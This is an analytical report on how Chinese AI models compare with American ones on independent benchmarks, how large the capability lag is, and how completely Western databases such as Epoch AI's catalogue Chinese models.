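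By the week of 16 to 22 November, K3 had overtaken Qwen3.8-Max in Arena's overall ranking, with 1,488 points to 1,484, according to IT之家's November summary. The two models were effectively level. Qwen's rating had fallen by 12 points since its first week on the list, while K3's had risen by three. New models start with few votes, and their ratings often move as more people try them.

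## Do Chinese models' scores hold up when outsiders test them?

Outsiders who rerun the tests that Chinese developers report usually get similar scores. The same models often do worse on newer or unpublished tests, but so do many Western ones. Much of the argument about Chinese AI is over which group's scores drop more.

A score that reflects general ability should survive two checks. Someone else should get about the same result on the same questions, and the model should do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Nearly every model loses something on new questions, because all developers train on much of the public web and tune their models to well-known tests. A fall is therefore evidence of inflation specific to Chinese models only if it exceeds the fall of comparable Western ones:

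excess fall = average fall of Chinese models − average fall of comparable Western models

### The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests

The AIME is an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with 30 questions a year. In late 2025 the researcher Gavin Leech used it to estimate the excess fall. A model that finished training in 2024 can't have seen the 2025 questions, but the 2024 questions had been online for months. Human contestants did about 4% better in 2025, so the new questions weren't harder for people.

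Leech compared seven Chinese and 12 Western entries, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score, and the Western ones 10.4%. If the two groups didn't differ, a gap this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so the result misses the usual 5% threshold. Leech then repeated the comparison with scores from GAIR, a research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and from the American testing firm Vals AI.

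| Source of scores | Average fall, Chinese models | Average fall, Western models | Excess fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 21% | 10.4% | 10.6 points |
| GAIR | 19.4% | 15.6% | 3.8 points |
| Vals AI | 11.2% | 10.8% | 0.4 points |

Leech discounted both replications because they included many weak models, and noted that the main result barely changed when limited to the best ones. That may be right, but Leech offered this explanation after seeing the results. Leaving Meta's models out of the Vals sample raised the excess only to about two points.

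The main sample is small, with seven Chinese entries from four companies. Two of the entries, Kimi K2 and Kimi K2-Instruct, appear to be the same model, but one lost 12.3 points and the other 20.1, so the test settings alone may account for a difference of nearly eight points. Alibaba's Qwen3 lost only 2.4% of its score, a smaller share than OpenAI's o4-mini lost.

The groups weren't closely matched either, since four of the seven Chinese entries answered without extended reasoning, compared with three of the 12 Western ones. Those four Chinese entries lost 25% of their score on average and the three Western ones lost 26%, though the Western average depends heavily on GPT-4o, whose score fell from 15% to 6%. Among models that did use extended reasoning, the three Chinese ones lost 15% on average and the nine Western ones lost 5%. That gap is based on only three Chinese models, one of which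 lost very little.

Most of the models also came out after the 2025 contest, so their developers could have trained on its questions. Only three entries clearly predate it, and of these, DeepSeek-V3 lost 13.2 points, GPT-4o lost 9.0 and OpenAI's o1 lost 2.9.

Together, the three comparisons suggest that some Chinese models from early 2025 lost more of their score on new mathematics questions than the leading American models did. The extra loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a tenth of their score. As Leech acknowledged, it isn't evidence that anyone trained on the test, because a model can learn a narrow skill without seeing the test.

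Contest mathematics has since become too easy for this purpose. On a mock AIME from 2025, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models.

### DeepSeek-V4 on unpublished tests

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of which are not public. One of those two is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and hidden test cases check the result. The other is a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table gives six of the nine results, in per cent (CAISI, 2026).

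| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mock contest) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |

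DeepSeek had reported 90.1 on GPQA, so its score held up in the independent run. V4-Pro roughly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all five science and mathematics tests, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

CAISI combined the results with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model succeeds is

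*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using the values that best fit all the results. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro had a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance. V4-Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

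CAISI contrasted its estimate of an eight-month lag with the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, on which V4-Pro looked similar to models only two months old. But in the same report, DeepSeek estimated that it was about three to six months behind in reasoning. The two organisations therefore disagree by less than the contrast between eight months and two suggests.

These results also don't show inflation specific to China. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored one point below V4-Pro on the public SWE-Bench Verified and three points below it on the private PortBench. CAISI had picked it as a reference because it was the only American model with a similar price and similar results on public tests. If V4-Pro's public score had been unusually inflated, it should have done clearly worse than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it did slightly better. This is only one pair of models, but it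 suggests that public software tests make weaker models from both countries look closer to the leaders than they are.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made a broader comparison of open and closed models, using separate sets of public and private benchmarks. It found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. A comparison of open and closed models can't separate the habits of Chinese developers from those of open-model developers in general. Private tests also tend to cover unusual tasks, so a model may do badly on them because the tasks are unfamiliar, even if nothing was wrong with its public scores.

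Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, takes a middle position in the newsletter Interconnects. He presumes that leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than leading American labs, because they want to appear close behind. But he also considers their models strong and calls it naive to attribute their scores entirely to overfitting. His view fits the AIME and CAISI results better than either extreme.

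### Moonshot's models

CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%, and was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro. It scored 56.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with GPT-5's 63.0%, and 40.0% on the hacking test Cybench, compared with 73.5%. Because all four tests use published questions, the lag in software and hacking suggests a real difference in ability, in addition to any effect of contamination.

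The newest government evaluation of a Moonshot model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

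The testers also had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route through it, so this success is weaker evidence of how K3 would do against a real network.

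K3's overall hacking score is based on those 41 flaws, and UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure full ability. Ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests, so the gap in what the public can do with these models is probably smaller. The results may also have become outdated quickly. By late October, a DeepSeek model ranked second overall in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

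### Can an American government tester be neutral?

CAISI has an interest in the result, because its parent department administers the chip export controls and a large American lead makes those controls look successful. CAISI announced its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and warned of dangers to national security. Outsiders can't repeat PortBench because the questions are secret. Hacking also makes up a fifth of the overall score, and another evaluator might reasonably have given that weight to writing or knowledge of Chinese.

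Several facts count against deliberate bias. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran V4-Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and published the score on each test. It also published findings that favour Chinese companies. V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it.

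Other testers have reached similar conclusions. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) describes the British institute's own analysis of 70 narrow hacking tests. GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier, and CAISI found the same closest match. V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of about five to eight months. The two institutes work together, so their agreement is not fully independent. Still, bias is very unlikely to explain CAISI's finding that V4-Pro trailed the leading American models. The eight-month figure is less certain because it depends on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted.

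### Why honest runs differ

A model usually picks its words partly at random, so its score varies from one run to the next. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 30 AIME questions, its score on a single run would typically be about seven points above or below 80%. Averaging 64 runs would reduce that to about one point. Real models get the same easy questions right nearly every time, so their scores vary less than this. Even so, a single run of a short test is poor evidence of a small difference.

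Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. Z.ai recommends that users ask GLM-5.2 for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI found that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without that format. A drop that large on the mock AIME would have moved GLM-5.2 from third to last among the five models in CAISI's table.

A model also scores higher if it has more time to think, as V4-Pro did on Humanity's Last Exam. CAISI limited how many tokens a model could use on each software or hacking task, and a model that reasons at length may hit such a limit before it finishes. Developers don't always set similar limits in their own tests. Leech reported that Moonshot's published results for one Kimi model came from a "heavy" mode that ran eight copies at once and combined their answers. Customers couldn't get this mode through the API.

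For tasks with many steps, scores also depend on the software that lets the model use tools and run programs. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, tools and token limits. This affects American models too, so comparing CAISI's score for a Chinese model with the score an American company reports for its own model would exaggerate the gap.

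Two hosts can also serve the same weights differently. Many save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, which is called quantization. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran an 8-bit version on its own servers, because Z.ai seems to serve that version. It then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA and the 2026 AIME.

To keep private test questions away from a model's developer, many testers run the model on another company's servers. But *How far behind are open models?* warns that these hosts sometimes slightly degrade open models' performance, which would widen the measured gap most on private benchmarks. This may explain part of the near-doubling on private tests. CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights itself, which isn't possible for closed models such as Qwen4-Max.

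Even the same tester can get different results for the same model. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the V8 test in early July 2026, and the joint assessment two weeks later scored it at 24%. That shift of nearly three points from the test set-up alone matters when comparing Chinese models, since K3 beat GLM-5.2 by only eight points in the joint assessment. The shift is much smaller than the 44-point gap between K3 and the American leaders.

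### Seven months and 2.7%

Two estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI report, says the best American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026.

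Epoch AI bases its estimate on its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks by a method like CAISI's. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after OpenAI released it.

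At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's data was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points, and the best American one was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 154.0. American models were last at Qwen3-Max's level just before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so China was about eight months behind. China's score was also 5.7% lower, which sounds like a much smaller gap but describes the same one.

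Percentage differences on this scale have little meaning. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, and acknowledges that the absolute values are arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap between Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro from 5.7% to 0.8% without changing either model.

Lynch's summary doesn't name the ranking behind the 2.7%. Earlier editions of the report calculated such gaps from votes on Chatbot Arena. If the new figure also comes from Arena, and the ratings are around 1,500, the American model leads by about 40 points and people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. Most users would barely notice that difference in a single conversation.

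Votes and benchmarks also measure different abilities. People can judge whether an answer is clear and pleasant more easily than whether a long proof is correct, so a Chinese model can be nearly level in votes but months behind on hard problems. Epoch AI leaves vote-based rankings out of the ECI because the index requires scores between 0 and 1.

Both estimates can be right because Epoch AI's is a three-year average of time lags on benchmarks and the other is a difference in rating during a single month. Epoch AI's is more useful for judging how far behind China is, since a lag in months means the same on any scale. Epoch AI notes that open-weight developers seem to optimise harder for benchmarks, so its estimate may be slightly too small.

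### How the gap changed in 2026

New estimates have appeared almost every month. Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared open and closed models for Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Most leading open models are Chinese, so this comparison is a fair substitute for a national one. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag in two ways in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

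| Period or model | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| January–May 2026 | Best open model against best closed model on the ECI (Edwards and Emberson) | 8 points, or four months |
| V4-Pro, April | CAISI's combined score | About eight months |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's combined score | About six months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage | 6% |
| Kimi K3, July | ECI, preliminary (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
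| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| October | China Daily's percentage | About 3% |

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule that counted an open model as having caught up if it beat an older closed model in at least 5% of simulated repeats of the data. When Edwards and Emberson required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. That fits better with the eight-point gap they found. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is about seven months of progress.

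The two figures for K3 differ because the indexes contain different tests. Short coding problems and agent tasks made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Moonshot had concentrated on these. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3. Of these, 24 were for vision or agents, and none covered hacking or very long texts. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but the selection favoured K3.

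K3's results in outside tests varied just as much. It led a ranking of website designs based on people's votes, with 1,679 points to 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. That gap means people would prefer K3's design to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of research-level mathematics, K3 scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. Someone could honestly say that China was ahead or far behind, depending on which result they cited.

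K3 doesn't seem to have changed the overall trend. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend set by earlier Chinese models. Its larger improvement on the Artificial Analysis index is therefore weak evidence that China's general progress had sped up.

These lags measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Catching up to the current American level can take longer. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a more capable model, to selected partners. Extrapolating from past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models will match it around March 2027, 11 months later, with a 90% range of late December 2026 to June 2027. The estimate assumes that no new chip restriction or research breakthrough will change the trend.

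In the autumn, a Mozilla report put the lag of China's open models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could then grow to nine months because of export controls, less mature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

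On 26 October, 박 reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model. It later fell to 13th, partly because newer models overtook it and probably also because a harder index was introduced on 27 October.

On sudo L7, Surge AI's advanced programming test, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both scored 16.7%, according to the leaderboard on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder were about level with them at 16.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI were far ahead, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 50.6%.

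## How often do Western databases miss Chinese models?

Nobody appears to have published a coverage rate for Chinese models in Western databases, meaning the share of a defined set of models that a database contains by a given date. Calculating one would require a complete list of some category of Chinese models, and no such list exists.

Epoch AI's database is the most useful one to examine, because Epoch describes its rules and searches in detail and others build on its data. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), takes its counts of important models from Epoch. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2026) also relies on Epoch's data. If charts from all three organisations show China with a similar share of the world's models, they are therefore not independent evidence of that share.

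### Four ways to miss a model

| Failure | Usual cause | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody working on the database came across the model | Search Chinese sources developer by developer |
| Late | Staff added the model weeks or months after its release | Wait before counting a recent period |
| Incomplete | The developer published no parameter or token count, or nobody ran the tests | Check the full table as well as the chart |
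| Excluded by rule | The model fails a test of importance, or the database keeps only one version | Use a dataset without that rule |

A model with an incomplete entry in Epoch AI's database can easily be mistaken for a missing one, because the interactive chart on Epoch's website shows only models with an estimate to plot. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) counted 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, about a thirtieth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. It listed another 86 that may have passed that level but lacked confirmed details. By October, the figures were 127 and 94, according to Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). A chart of known training compute would therefore have left out just over half of the candidates in April and about 43% in October.

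Late entries distort comparisons between years. The AI Index used a copy of Epoch's data from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the end of 2025, and reported that fewer notable models came out in 2025 (95) than in 2024 (98). But Epoch had had more than 13 months to find the 2024 models, so the drop may disappear as staff add more entries for 2025.

An entry can also have the wrong date. In the table behind its estimate of China's lag, Epoch AI dates one entry for the second version of Kimi K2 to 5 September 2024. That is ten months before Moonshot released the first version, and another row has the correct year, 2025. The error evidently didn't affect the estimate, because it would have put K2 well ahead of every American model in September 2024, and Epoch found that China had never been less than four months behind.

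### How Epoch AI looks for Chinese models

To find models that the English-language press had overlooked, Rahman and colleagues searched in fifteen other languages, including Chinese, using the most popular search engine for each. They searched for three to six AI terms in each language and read the first 100 results for each term, or at most 600 results per language.

To search in Chinese, Rahman and colleagues translated terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" with Google Translate and entered the translations into Baidu. They then checked whether each model in the results had been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They called Chinese-language media one of their most fruitful sources and reported finding many large models that were new to them. They also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass for models missing from the database.

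This is the best available evidence that Epoch's coverage of China used to be poor. If a few machine-translated searches turned up many unfamiliar large models in early 2024, a count of Chinese models taken from the database in 2023 would have been too low. The searches probably missed some models too, because Chinese companies usually call a large model 大模型, and a literal translation of an English phrase may not match the wording of their announcements.

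Searches of academic papers turned up no large models that the other methods had missed, so news and leaderboards seem to matter more than journals for models of this size.

After the first search, Epoch AI automated the process. The program searched in five of the fifteen languages each month, so it covered Chinese once a quarter, and it aimed to find any model within three months of its release. Epoch now says it also runs a weekly search through Google's search service and aims to add major models within two weeks. Google is poor at finding posts on WeChat public accounts, so the weekly search probably finds many Chinese models only after a news site has written about them.

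Another way to find models is to search Hugging Face, where Rahman and colleagues looked for those with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. This method favours open-weight developers with users abroad. It misses closed models, which have no downloads to count, and models that appear only on ModelScope.

Other Western trackers have similar trouble. Blankvoort found that about ten companies dominated the Chinese entries in the European Open Source AI Index, but warned that the index might be biased towards certain models. If it misses smaller developers, Chinese AI will look more concentrated than it is.

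### Rules that could count against Chinese models

Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a page of the documentation for its model database, sets two levels of rules. To enter the database, a model must have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have been trained. The database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026.

Epoch then marks a model as notable if it meets at least one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
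- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- the best performance in the world on a task of real interest, usually shown by a recognised benchmark;
- historical importance, or similar importance in the judgement of Epoch's staff.

The citation test is hard to pass for products without papers, because a company that announces a model on WeChat and sells it through an app gives researchers nothing obvious to cite. The test has also become stricter. The *Epoch Database Guide*, an older set of Epoch AI's rules, required only 1,000 citations. The change matters less for DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish widely read reports in English, than for a company that publishes only in Chinese.

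The cost test gets harder to pass as American companies spend more. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Once the most expensive model in the world costs more than about $558 million to train, a model as cheap as V3 no longer qualifies on cost, however good it is. Epoch also needs information to estimate a model's cost, and companies such as ByteDance publish very little.

Epoch's one-million-user test should help Chinese consumer products qualify, because a million is a low bar in a country where 602 million people use generative AI. Even MiniMax's modest chatbot passed it in 2025. But Epoch's staff still have to find the user count, which may be in a Chinese-language filing, and work out which model the app was using.

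Chinese benchmarks aren't at an obvious disadvantage. A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a respected peer-reviewed venue. C-Eval would almost certainly qualify. SuperCLUE's status is less clear because CLUE's own team chooses and tests the models. The harder condition is that the model must be the best in the world. SenseTime's "No. 1 in China" result wouldn't meet it, and a ranking that includes only Chinese models can't show that a model does.

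Epoch also prefers to list only the version of a model family that used the most compute, unless another version is notable in its own right. This rule applies to both Chinese and American models, but it could hide Chinese progress that comes from better post-training rather than a larger training run.

Some evidence suggests that the notability rules have favoured other countries. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute in China, it used its full database rather than only the notable models, because Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically". That could mean Chinese models were less important, that the rules recognise their importance less well, or both.

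### A check on named models

In the same study, which used data from 7 January 2025, Epoch wrote that it might still cover Chinese models less well than others, despite a focused effort to improve. It believed the gaps were limited among frontier models, meaning the largest ones.

One way to test this is to look for well-known models from 2025 and 2026. The table uses two lists, both as of June 2026. The first is an index of Epoch AI's web pages for individual models in its capability data, which covers only part of the database. The second is Alan Thompson's *Models Table*, a Western catalogue of more than 800 language models.

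| Model | Developer | Page at Epoch AI | In Thompson's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | Yes | Yes |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | No | Yes |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | ByteDance | No | Yes |
| Seed 2.0 | ByteDance | No | No |
| Hunyuan T1 | Tencent | No | Yes |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | No | Yes |
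| ERNIE 5.0 | Baidu | No | Yes, as a preview |

Epoch AI's index has 34 pages for Qwen models and 20 for DeepSeek models, but none for ByteDance's Doubao and Seed lines, Tencent's Hunyuan and Hy lines, or Baidu's ERNIE. Epoch's table of capability scores up to December 2025 also has no models from these lines.

Qwen3-Max is closed but has both a page and a score, so closed weights can't be the whole explanation. Western testers can also use at least some of ByteDance's models. Artificial Analysis' *Doubao Seed Code* covers one, and NC-Bench, a smaller benchmark site, has results for Seed 2.0 Mini and Seed 2.0 Lite. Epoch may have had too few suitable test results for the three companies' models.

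Most of these companies are in Epoch's wider database. The AI Index's chart of organisations, which uses Epoch's data, shows three notable models from ByteDance in 2025 and one from Baidu. ByteDance's Doubao-pro also appears in the AI Index's chart of training compute. Tencent isn't among the 20 organisations shown in the first chart. The last five have one model each and seem to be in alphabetical order, ending at "H", so Tencent may have had one notable model and been left out because its name comes later in the alphabet. The main problem for ByteDance and Baidu is therefore incomplete data on their models' ability, since both companies are in the database.

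A Hong Kong test shows how much the result depends on what counts as a match. The first ten general-purpose Chinese models listed in HKU Business School's *LLM Reasoning*, in alphabetical order, come from ten developers:

- Six of the developers have at least one model with a page at Epoch: Alibaba, Baichuan, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai).
- The other four don't: 360, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.
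- Only two of the ten models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, clearly have pages of their own. The entry for Moonshot's model says only "Kimi", which is too vague to match.

For these ten entries, the coverage rate is 60% by developer and about 20% by model. Neither figure applies to Epoch's whole database, and ten models are too few for a general estimate.

Epoch AI's judgement holds up well for the best-known open models. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, has no page in the June index, but Epoch included it in a later table of scores. But the judgement was about training compute in January 2025, and it is less convincing for ability in 2026, when some leading closed models had no score.

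Thompson's table covers Tencent and Baidu better but lists no ByteDance model from the first half of 2026. It also gives parameter counts for many closed models whose developers haven't published any, so a wide catalogue like this can be more reliable evidence that a model exists than of its size.

### Thirty notable models and 446 filings

The AI Index, which uses Epoch's data, counted 30 notable Chinese models and 50 American ones in 2025. In the same year, 446 generative AI services completed the CAC's filing procedure. The first count covers only notable models and the second covers services, so the ratio of 30 to 446, about 7%, does not mean that Epoch missed 93% of Chinese models.

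That calculation is invalid because the 30 models aren't a subset of the 446 services, and not all of the 446 belonged in Epoch's count. The AI Index lists four notable DeepSeek models for 2025, which probably added nothing to the 446 because DeepSeek was already on the CAC list. The 446 also include services that don't count as notable models, such as the Mercedes-Benz car assistant, which runs on a ByteDance model.

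A proper coverage rate would be

coverage rate = eligible models in the database ÷ all eligible models

with the same rule on both lines. For example, a researcher could count every Chinese language model released in 2025 that its developer trained from scratch with more than 10²³ FLOP. The CAC list can supply names of developers to investigate, but the researcher would have to find the compute elsewhere. The figure of 1,509 Chinese large models by July 2025, which Science and Technology Daily (2025) also reported, can't serve as the bottom line either, because it came without a published rule.

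The AI Index warns that Epoch's list is a manual selection and "not a census of all AI models". The counts of 30 and 50 also depend on the rule for assigning models to countries. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so one model can count for two countries. For example, Nvidia built NVILA-8B with four American universities and Tsinghua, and Epoch's table lists its countries as China and the United States.

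Epoch's study of Chinese compute used a slightly different rule, counting a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it was headquartered in mainland China. A model by staff at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be American under this rule, but could count as Chinese under the AI Index's. The AI Index also counts Hong Kong separately.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

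Ecologists have a way to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have marks. The same method works for two lists of models, if finding a model for one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other:

total ≈ list A × list B ÷ overlap

Suppose list A has 40 Chinese models, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List A then contains 20 of list B's 50 models, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all the models that exist, the total is

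40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

The two lists contain 70 different models between them, so an estimated 30 are on neither. List A would cover 40% of the estimated total and list B 50%.

This estimate is usually too low for AI models, because everybody finds the famous ones. Imagine that there are 100 models, of which 20 are famous and 80 obscure. Each list has all 20 famous models and a random quarter of the obscure ones, so each has 40 in total. On average, five obscure models will be on both lists by chance. The overlap is therefore 25, and the formula gives

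40 × 40 ÷ 25 = 64

The estimate is 36 models too low. A researcher who knew which models were famous could correct it by estimating each group separately. The famous models give 20 × 20 ÷ 20 = 20 and the obscure ones 20 × 20 ÷ 5 = 80, which add up to the correct total of 100. With real models, fame is a matter of degree, so splitting them into groups would reduce the error but not remove it.

Copying between lists causes the same problem. Owen and Rahman write in *Acknowledgements* that Epoch has used both Thompson's table and the OpenCompass leaderboard to find models. Some models are on Epoch's list because they were on one of the others, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

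The two June 2026 lists show how badly the method can fail. Thompson's table names at least 16 Chinese developers with a language model from the first half of 2026. Epoch's index has pages for 2026 models from five developers, and all five are among the 16. The formula gives

16 × 5 ÷ 5 = 16

This suggests that no developer is missing from both lists. But ByteDance released Seed 2.0 in that period and is on neither.

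The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers mainly open weights from Hugging Face and the other mainly closed services in China, few models will be on both. Someone who doesn't know that ByteDance uses both "Doubao" and "Seed", or that 混元 is Tencent's Hunyuan, will also count some matches as different models, which raises the estimate further. A good two-list study of Chinese models would need two lists with separate origins, one rule for what counts as a model, and someone who reads Chinese to check the matches.

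### Which omissions would change a conclusion?

Omissions affect model counts the most, since every missing model lowers the total by one. Epoch lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. Even so, if it found every American model, it would have to have missed 20 of 50 Chinese ones for China to draw level. That's possible, but it seems unlikely for models important enough to qualify.

How a database counts model versions could affect China's total as much as how well it searches for Chinese models. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025, more than a third of China's total. Counting only one or two Qwen models a year would lower that total by more than finding a few unknown start-ups would raise it. Applying the same limit to American developers would also lower the American total, because OpenAI had 19 notable models and Google had 12.

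#### The trend in compute

Omissions matter less when measuring how fast the largest training runs are growing. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. For its study of China, Epoch AI ranked Chinese models and all others separately. From 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others, it kept those that were in their group's top ten at release, then narrowed these to language models and models that combine text with other media, leaving 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

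The compute of the Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for the rest of the world. At China's rate, its models would have needed about two years to reach the amount of compute that models elsewhere had in January 2025.

An obscure small model can't affect this result, because it would never have been in the top ten. Epoch also repeated the calculation with only the largest model at each date. The growth factors became 3.1 for China and 4.2 for the others, so the other nine models in the top ten could change without much effect on the Chinese trend. Choosing the trend line by a different statistical rule made more difference. It gave a growth factor of 3.5 for China and shortened the catch-up time to about a year and a half.

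The greater danger is that the database's coverage of the largest models gets worse over time. Suppose China's frontier grows fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. If the database includes the largest models at the start, but by the end its largest model is only half the size of the true largest, it will show 16 ÷ 2 = 8-fold growth over two years, or about 2.8-fold a year. If it missed the largest models by the same factor throughout, the growth rate would be correct and only the level would be too low.

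This could be happening now, since the compute of Kimi K3, Qwen4-Max and Seed2.0 is hard or impossible to estimate from what their developers have disclosed. Even in Epoch's December 2025 table, the largest Chinese figure, 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen3-Max, was labeled "speculative", meaning the true value could be up to 30 times higher or lower. At the bottom of that range, Qwen3-Max would have used less compute than DeepSeek-V3, and at the top nearly as much as the table's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest American models.

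Missing compute figures aren't mainly a Chinese problem, though. The same table has figures for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, but none for OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Stanford HAI cautions that recent comparisons of compute between the two countries can't be fully substantiated because American companies don't report theirs. Missing American data could bias the comparison as much as missing Chinese data.

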